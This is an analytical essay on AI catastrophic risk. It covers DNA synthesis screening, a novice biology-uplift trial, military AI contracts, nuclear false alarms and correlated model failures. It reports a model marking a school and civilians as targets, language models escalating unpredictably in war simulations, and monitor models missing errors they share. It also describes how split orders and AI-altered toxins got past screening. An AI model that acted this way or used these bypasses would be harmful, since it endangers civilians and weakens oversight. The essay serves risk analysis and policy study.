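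One of the materials is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from customers' sequences. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a design on a computer into physical genetic material. Equipment is harder to control because most of it is ordinary and has many legitimate buyers. But a laboratory can refuse to let a stranger use its equipment, and its biosafety officer can ask what an experiment is for.

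Much of the skill is tacit: people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. For instance, an experienced biologist can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy, while a beginner may not realize it until the experiment has failed. Each failure also takes time and gives colleagues, suppliers or the police another chance to notice the work.

Lack of skill stops most novices, but for a trained virologist, a supplier's refusal may be the bigger obstacle. Neither barrier would stop a government with its own laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). A virus can also escape from a laboratory, as at Pirbright, without anyone having to get past any of these barriers.

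### How a supplier checks an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and other responsible suppliers screen DNA orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The second step is necessary because a vaccine laboratory may legitimately order the same sequence as a terrorist would. It is also harder. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a US Senate committee that suppliers have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

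Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a shared screening protocol. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. He wants a law that binds every supplier. Such a law would also help his company against cheaper rivals, but he may still be right about the incentive to skip screening.

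*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This figure understates how much DNA gets screened, because most major suppliers screen and some small ones may screen without disclosing it. But a malicious buyer needs only one or a few careless suppliers, so their number matters more to that buyer than their market share.

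IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. In a market of 700 companies, nearly 140 could still not do both. IFP also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which companies those are.

### Where screening is compulsory

Most countries have no law requiring suppliers to screen. The table shows the legal position in November 2026. It uses Mehta and Hopkins's survey for every country except the United States, which has issued a new policy since the survey.

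| Place | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | If it passes, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA there |
| United Kingdom | Official guidance since October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
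| New Zealand | Stalled bill | If it passes, suppliers |
| China | No national guidance | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow the consortium's protocol |

Under the US policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, the US standards institute. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to block any job that verified software has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

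Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Gronvall also worries about the benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

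The government has also been slow. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace an earlier screening framework within 90 days, and the new policy came out 15 months late. NIST now has less than a year to write the standards and test the software, without guaranteed funding. A later administration could revise the whole policy. A law would be harder to undo, and a bill that two senators introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis suppliers, whoever their customers are.

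Mehta and Hopkins think a requirement across the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That seems too hopeful, because a buyer could still use the other half of the market. China alone has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

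### Orders from an organisation with no laboratory

To test this barrier, researchers at MIT divided the genetic material for a pandemic virus and for a toxin into pieces, and ordered between two and eight pieces from each of 38 suppliers (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*). They ordered in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. The team first reported the results in 2024, but the test covered the screening practices of October 2023, according to the team's own summary, quoted by UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre.

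Zakaria and colleagues give the count as 36 of the 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. That leaves 24 of the 25 non-members. Membership therefore made almost no difference in this test, although all the members had promised to screen.

The suppliers had not broken the law. US rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover DNA that could produce a whole virus, but not fragments of it. No company shipped enough DNA to make the virus, but together they did, and none could see what the others had sent. More accurate software at each company would not have fixed this. Edison and colleagues want the law to treat the fragments as strictly as the complete virus, which would at least give every supplier a duty to ask questions.

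The new US policy might not have stopped the orders either. The fictitious organisation had no federal grant, so its orders would have faced the new checks only if suppliers chose to apply them to all customers. Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to do so, according to 王, but he warns that a buyer could still split an order among several suppliers.

### AI-altered toxins and the repair of the software

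Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. AI tools for protein design can change a protein's building blocks while keeping its overall shape, and perhaps its function, so the software might not recognise a redesigned toxin. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft.

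Jacob Beal, one of the researchers, ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through the screening software that his team makes at RTX BBN Technologies. The Tech (2025) reports that the software caught almost none of them. The researchers then worked discreetly for ten months with the makers of the screening tools to repair them, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade site GlobalSpec.

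The experiment took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would be poisonous. An attacker would not know either, and would probably have to order several versions and test them. If the software caught each version 97% of the time, independently, someone who ordered ten would have a 26% chance of getting at least one through, but would almost certainly set off an alarm. A failed jailbreak may have few consequences for an attacker, while a flagged DNA order can give a supplier a name and a delivery address. This protection depends on somebody following up on the alarm, so the reporting duty in the new US policy may matter as much as the software.

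Zakaria and colleagues report less encouraging results from later tests. The repaired tools varied in performance and still had significant difficulty detecting AI-altered sequences in fragments. Still, the repairs fixed much of the weakness, and nobody is publicly known to have exploited it beforehand. Toxins also do not spread from person to person, so one that screening missed could kill people but would not cause a pandemic.

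### A trial with 153 novices

A buyer whose order gets through still has to do the laboratory work, and a language model might make up for a lack of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

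The participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using safe substitutes. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

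Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

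Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected when they planned the trial, which was about 19% with the internet alone and 40% with models. At the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This uses the data better than counting only the nine people who finished, but it deserves less trust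 than an analysis fixed in advance because they chose it after seeing the results.

Participants struggled most with assembling DNA and producing a virus. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices have difficulty spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show careful handling.

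The trial casts some doubt on Esvelt's statement to the Senate that many high-school students could now assemble the pieces of a dangerous virus. He may have had in mind students with a good teacher, and these novices had no teacher. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock, and the researchers had simplified the assembly task. A novice working in secret would have to arrange all of that.

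### What developers have found since

AI developers set their own thresholds for biological risk, much as OpenAI does for hacking. They rely largely on written exams, expert opinion and exercises in planning an experiment on paper when judging whether a model has reached a threshold.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and outsiders can't easily check either judgement.

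Anthropic's finding is consistent with the trial. A well-resourced group can hire trained staff, who can tell good advice from bad and carry it out. The novices in Massachusetts often could do neither. A model might therefore greatly help a small team of biologists while doing little for a student. The trial did not measure how much a model helps such a team.

The models have also changed since the trial, which began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and added GPT-5 only in its final weeks. Better models could avoid some of the errors that Hong and colleagues recorded, such as wrong sequences. They note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of these. Other difficulties, such as clumsy handling, might last longer. People are also getting better at using models, and the participants had only four hours of training. The trial gave only a rough estimate of how much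 the models of 2025 would help a novice, and it can't show how much a 2026 model would. A second trial would need newer models and probably either many more participants or more time for each of them.

### Will the barriers hold?

Some people think practical obstacles will keep protecting the public even as models improve. Their best evidence is the trial, in which models that had beaten experts on written biology tests did not measurably help novices finish the work, even though conditions were much easier than a real attacker would face.

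Mehta and Hopkins are more pessimistic, arguing that AI now has a role in nearly every stage of making a biological weapon, including design and the acquisition of materials, and that automated laboratories add to the danger. A laboratory that runs experiments for paying customers could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked. It would also be one more organisation that could refuse the work, provided it asked what the experiment was for. Listing the stages where AI has a role doesn't show how much it helps at any of them, and the trial found at most a modest effect.

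Modest effects at several stages can combine into a large one. As an invented example, suppose that a would-be attacker has to get past four independent barriers, with a 10% chance at each. The chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI doubled the chance at one barrier, the overall chance would double to 2 in 10,000. If it doubled the chance at all four, the overall chance would rise to 16 in 10,000. Real barriers are not fully independent, because a trained biologist would find several easier at once.

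By the same arithmetic, if AI doubled the chance of getting past three barriers but better screening by suppliers cut the chance at the fourth from 10% to 1%, the chance of getting past all four would be 0.8 in 10,000, slightly lower than at the start. Progress in AI may reduce the need for skill whatever governments do, but governments can decide whether suppliers have to screen.

The trial is good evidence that a novice with a mid-2025 model was unlikely to succeed, but it does not show the same for trained people, who depend less on a model's help and more on finding a willing supplier. Repeating the MIT team's test after October 2027, with one customer who has a federal grant and another who does not, would show how much difference the new policy has made.

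## Armed forces and nuclear command

A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, but an AI company has much less freedom to refuse when the customer is its own government, as Anthropic found in 2026. Some government customers also have nuclear weapons, which could cause a global catastrophe even without AI.

### How civilian models reach the military

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of tools on the department's classified networks. The military also gets models through other companies' products. Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, relied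 on Anthropic's Claude until the department had Claude replaced.

Outsiders can check much less once a model is in military use. The Intercept had to sue to get the contract papers, and many of the 400 pages were heavily redacted. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes that wording.

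A federal judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, so it presumably could not monitor or withdraw Claude there as it can on its own servers. Such a deployment is a little like an open-weight release to one customer.

War also makes the model's task harder. An enemy who learns what a model looks for can build decoys or plant false messages, so test scores from civilian settings probably overstate how well it will perform in war. Officers may have only minutes to check an answer. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, found that many armed forces still lacked clear safety standards for buying AI.

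### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Google and xAI agreed to that condition and removed some restrictions from their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI also agreed, but at first supplied the ordinary version of ChatGPT with its usual refusals.

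After Anthropic refused to give in, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

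Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she reasoned in part that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology just days before the designation, which he would hardly have done if he feared sabotage.

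On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel order by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

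The department's worry about refusals is reasonable. A commander cannot negotiate with a software company in the middle of an operation, and a refusal then could lead to deaths. That is a reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weak reason to make contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

By 10 September the Department of Defense had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). One supplier's limits therefore did little to constrain the department. OpenAI now says its own contracts forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial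 Intelligence*, 2026). If so, the department has accepted limits from OpenAI much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. How much those limits restrain the department depends on who decides whether an operation breaks them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted to reporters that relying on only one model had been a mistake. Having several models protects the department if one supplier leaves or falls behind, but it would protect against a model's errors only if somebody compared their answers.

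### Advice, targets and nuclear command

Military uses of AI differ in how much they leave to people. In decision support, a model summarises reports or compares plans, and an officer decides. In target selection, it picks out people, vehicles or buildings to attack, and either an officer approves each one or the weapon strikes by itself. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the warning sensors, communication links, weapons and people involved in ordering a nuclear strike or preventing an unauthorised one. These categories overlap. For example, a summary that leaves out the school beside a barracks affects the choice of target.

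The American firm Vals AI tested target selection by showing models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asking them to draw boxes around military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests. It also drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. A second test used satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did.

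US missiles reportedly hit that school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren. The test is not evidence that AI had any part in the strike. A real targeting team should also have maps that identify schools and analysts to check them.

The test shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from its maker's rules. Anthropic had announced on 8 October that customers may not use Claude to build targeting software, and it called the results "not acceptable". Behaviour also changes between versions. Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, against 92% for Opus 5.5, so an armed force that approves one version would have to test the next one too.

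Poor target selection can kill many people without causing a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for such a catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They think a swarm of armed drones could perhaps do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, but they doubt that states or terrorists will soon build enough of them to reach the threshold. They are more worried about nuclear weapons, and describe six ways AI could make nuclear weapons more likely to be used.

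| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software authorises a launch, or draws up a target list that nobody reviews |
| Pressure on human decisions | Leaders rush because they believe the enemy's AI lets it act faster |
| AI in surrounding systems | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence database affects the nuclear forces |
| Distorted information | Faked evidence persuades one state that another is about to attack |
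| Cyberattacks | An intrusion into a conventional system looks like an attack on nuclear command |
| Strategic stability | Drones that can track missile submarines make their owner fear losing them |

In the last case, a leader might strike first on purpose. The others mostly involve escalation that nobody properly chose. Leaders may act on wrong information, people and machines may fail together, or, in what Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation, a third party may provoke two nuclear states into war.

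Of the six pathways, full automation of nuclear launch gets the most attention but seems the least likely. Few states appeared interested in it in 2023. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which its leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the arsenal with only a few people involved. The other five pathways do not require anyone to hand over the launch decision.

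### How an error could grow

The first danger is over-reliance, in which people accept a machine's advice without checking it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew, who had been trained to trust the system and had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen on board.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are a poor guide to how often officers would make the same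 mistake. If officers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI might make them trust it more than no course at all. Superiors can also push staff to use AI. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring him work they haven't run through AI at least once.

Another danger is that two sides' systems react to each other. Suppose one country's software classifies a rival's exercise as preparation for war and recommends moving missiles out of their bases. The rival's software detects the movement and recommends a higher alert, which the first system treats as confirmation. If each side responds with 80% of the force of the other's last step, the tenth response has about a tenth the force of the original step. At 120%, it has about six times the force. Even if faster software left that percentage unchanged, ten responses could take minutes instead of days, leaving diplomats little time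 to intervene.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. No human teams played the same scenarios, so the results don't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The models also date from 2023, and real leaders have advisers and allies and are afraid of dying. The simulation is therefore better evidence that models can be unpredictable than that a government using one would start a war.

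### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced serious errors without modern AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, NORAD, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system, which fits Sagan's view that safety measures can cause accidents. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, but fighters had already taken off.

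On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts again showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number displayed kept changing and differed from one command post to another, and the sensors again showed nothing. A failed 46-cent computer chip had been putting false numbers into the messages.

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he could not yet be sure. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

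In the two American cases, officers could compare the warning with readings from separate sensors. AI could weaken that check if it merged all the data into one assessment and nobody looked at the separate readings. Petrov had no confirmation from other sensors when he made his report, so his doubts about the machine mattered more.

A false alarm is easier to doubt in quiet times than in a crisis. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. An officer would then have good reason to believe it, even if the cause was another broken chip.

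### Could AI reduce such errors?

AI might have caught some of these faults. In 1980, software could have detected that the displays disagreed with the sensors, and a model trained on enough satellite images might have recognised sunlight on clouds. A paper in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross lists faster threat identification and more precise targeting among AI's possible benefits on the battlefield. If leaders got a reliable warning sooner, they would also have longer to think.

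Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning model partly on simulations. Such a model might have classified the 1979 alarm, which was a simulation, as a real attack. Better surveillance can also be dangerous when it works, because a country that learns its rival can find its submarines may feel pressure to use its missiles before it loses them.

The benefit of AI is easier to test in conventional targeting, at least in principle, because investigators could compare civilian deaths in similar strikes planned with and without it. But armed forces keep most of the necessary records secret.

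### Promises of human control

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

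Their votes are consistent with wanting humans to control missile launches. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should decide on nuclear use. India told a UN committee the same in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and none of these promises comes with inspections.

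The promises also differ in scope. A promise that covers only the decision would be kept even if a president had five minutes to act on a machine's summary, because the president would still decide. All three false alarms began in the warning systems. The General Assembly's wording would cover those systems too, which might be one reason nuclear-armed states were less willing to accept it.

Talks since then have achieved little. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

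Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to continue for up to two years. Around 100 countries had supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Even a treaty might not cover the civilian models that armies buy. Boulanin and colleagues point out that these talks have concentrated on AI developed for military use, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the military use of civilian AI because it was outside their mandate.

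## How local failures could add up to global harm

Most of the failures of 2026 harmed a few organisations each, and most of the world never noticed them. Failures like these could still lead to a global catastrophe. There might be so many that one eventually turns out very badly, many organisations might fail at once, or separate harms might make each other worse.

How local failures could add up to global harm depends on the kind of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear pathways, in which each step leads to the next, from non-linear ones, in which feedback and cascades make the result far larger than the cause. It classes biological weapons as linear: a model helps somebody make a pathogen, that person releases it, and people die. One failure of this kind could be enough to cause global harm, whereas a break-in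 at a single hospital or power company would normally have to combine with many other failures to do comparable damage.

### Many holders, each fairly careful

Suppose that *N* organisations each hold a copy of a dangerous model's weights, and that each has a chance *p* of losing control of its copy in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that nobody loses control is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one loss is:

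1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Holders | Chance of at least one loss a year, *p* = 1% | The same, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

If the number of holders grows tenfold, each has to become about ten times as reliable to keep the total risk the same. More years have the same effect as more holders. Five organisations that each keep a copy for ten years have a 39.5% chance of at least one loss, the same as fifty that each keep one for a year.

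Real holders are not equally reliable. Suppose 49 of the 50 each have a 0.1% chance of losing control and the last has a 45.1% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one loss is 47.7%. Bringing the worst holder up to the standard of the others would cut that chance to 4.9%, while improving any one of the others would barely change it. The difference matters even more if a thief looks for the weakest holder.

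A loss also need not lead to a catastrophe, since the thief may keep the weights secret or use them for fraud. Suppose one loss in 1,000 did. If 500 holders each had a 1% chance of losing a copy in a given year, they would lose five copies a year on average, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.5% a year. The formula is a good reason to worry about the number of holders, but it can't produce a forecast because nobody has measured either rate for AI.

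### One mistaken developer is enough

A developer may also spread a dangerous capability deliberately, believing that publishing it will do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this risk, too, depends on how many people are able to act. In its model, several people could each take the same step, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everybody. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error, and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. If the true value is negative, the most optimistic person may still act, even if all the others hold back. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

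Let *p* now be the chance that one developer wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of their examples, the release has a true value of −1, and the developers' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%, even though none of them is selfish or unusually careless.

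Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Open-weight release resembles this case because one developer can do it alone and nobody can reverse it. When Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest model in 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was already available to anyone. Z.AI's release was not necessarily a mistake, since defenders also use open models.

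The model needs two corrections to fit AI companies. Companies hope to gain customers from a release, which makes release more likely than honest error alone would. They also read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If four developers always made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for one developer.

The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", is for people in this position to be more reluctant to act alone. They could share their reasoning, accept a majority vote, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where a typical error has a size of 1, each of two developers should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which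 combines genes from different organisms. A conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The objection is weaker for model weights, because a developer that waits can still publish them next year. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of many governments can veto an agreement, some good agreements will fail because one government misjudged them.

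### Failures that happen together

The formula assumes that the holders fail independently, but many organisations depend on the same suppliers. If fifty hospitals run separate computer systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a shutdown in a year, it is extremely unlikely that all fifty will shut down in the same year. If they all rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing, and its failure shuts down every hospital, the chance of losing all fifty is 1%.

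| | Fifty independent hospitals | Fifty with one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of shutdowns a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance of all fifty | Practically zero | 1% |

This is a common-cause failure between organisations instead of inside one. The average number of shutdowns is the same as when hospitals fail independently, but the harm is probably greater. When one hospital closes, its neighbours can take its patients, but when all fifty close, no neighbours are left to take them. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that shut down in a year, so that two do four times as much harm as one. If one shutdown does one unit of harm, the expected harm is about 0.75 units a year for the independent hospitals and 25 for those that share a supplier. The shared supplier would have to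 fail about 34 times less often for the expected harm to be equal.

A good supplier might manage that, because it can afford security staff that a small hospital cannot. It can also protect every customer at once, as Cloudflare did against the PHP attacks. Sharing a supplier can therefore be sensible, as long as the supplier is much more reliable.

The table also shows that it is better to have few places that can fail when a single loss is enough to do the damage, as with stolen weights, but better to have many when the danger is that everyone stops working at once. A government that moved all its hospitals' computer systems and all its copies of a dangerous model to one very secure cloud company would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk that all the hospitals fail together.

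Shared faults have already affected AI companies. Irregular's mistakes exposed outsiders to models from three competing developers. The damage was far less than that of fifty closed hospitals, but being competitors did not protect the companies from a common fault.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An organisation can try to avoid shared faults by using models from several companies, but this works only if the models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions by counting how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

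When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. If this continues, a buyer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer errors, but the two models will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

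The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Developers who use one model to monitor another could have the same problem.

These figures may exaggerate the dependence. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would agree more often than random guessers. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do and on which models and questions are compared. A fairer baseline would probably reduce the gap between observed and expected agreement, but it is less likely to explain why the best models agree most.

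Researchers call the use of one algorithm, or a few similar ones, across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the idea, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than if each had made its own, less accurate judgements. Hedden and Raghavan later concluded, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and doubted that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

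Their argument is about decisions such as hiring and lending, and may not apply to security. An attacker who finds a request that fools one company's model has good reason to try it on the others, whereas an employer does not search for applicants whom every other employer's software misjudges.

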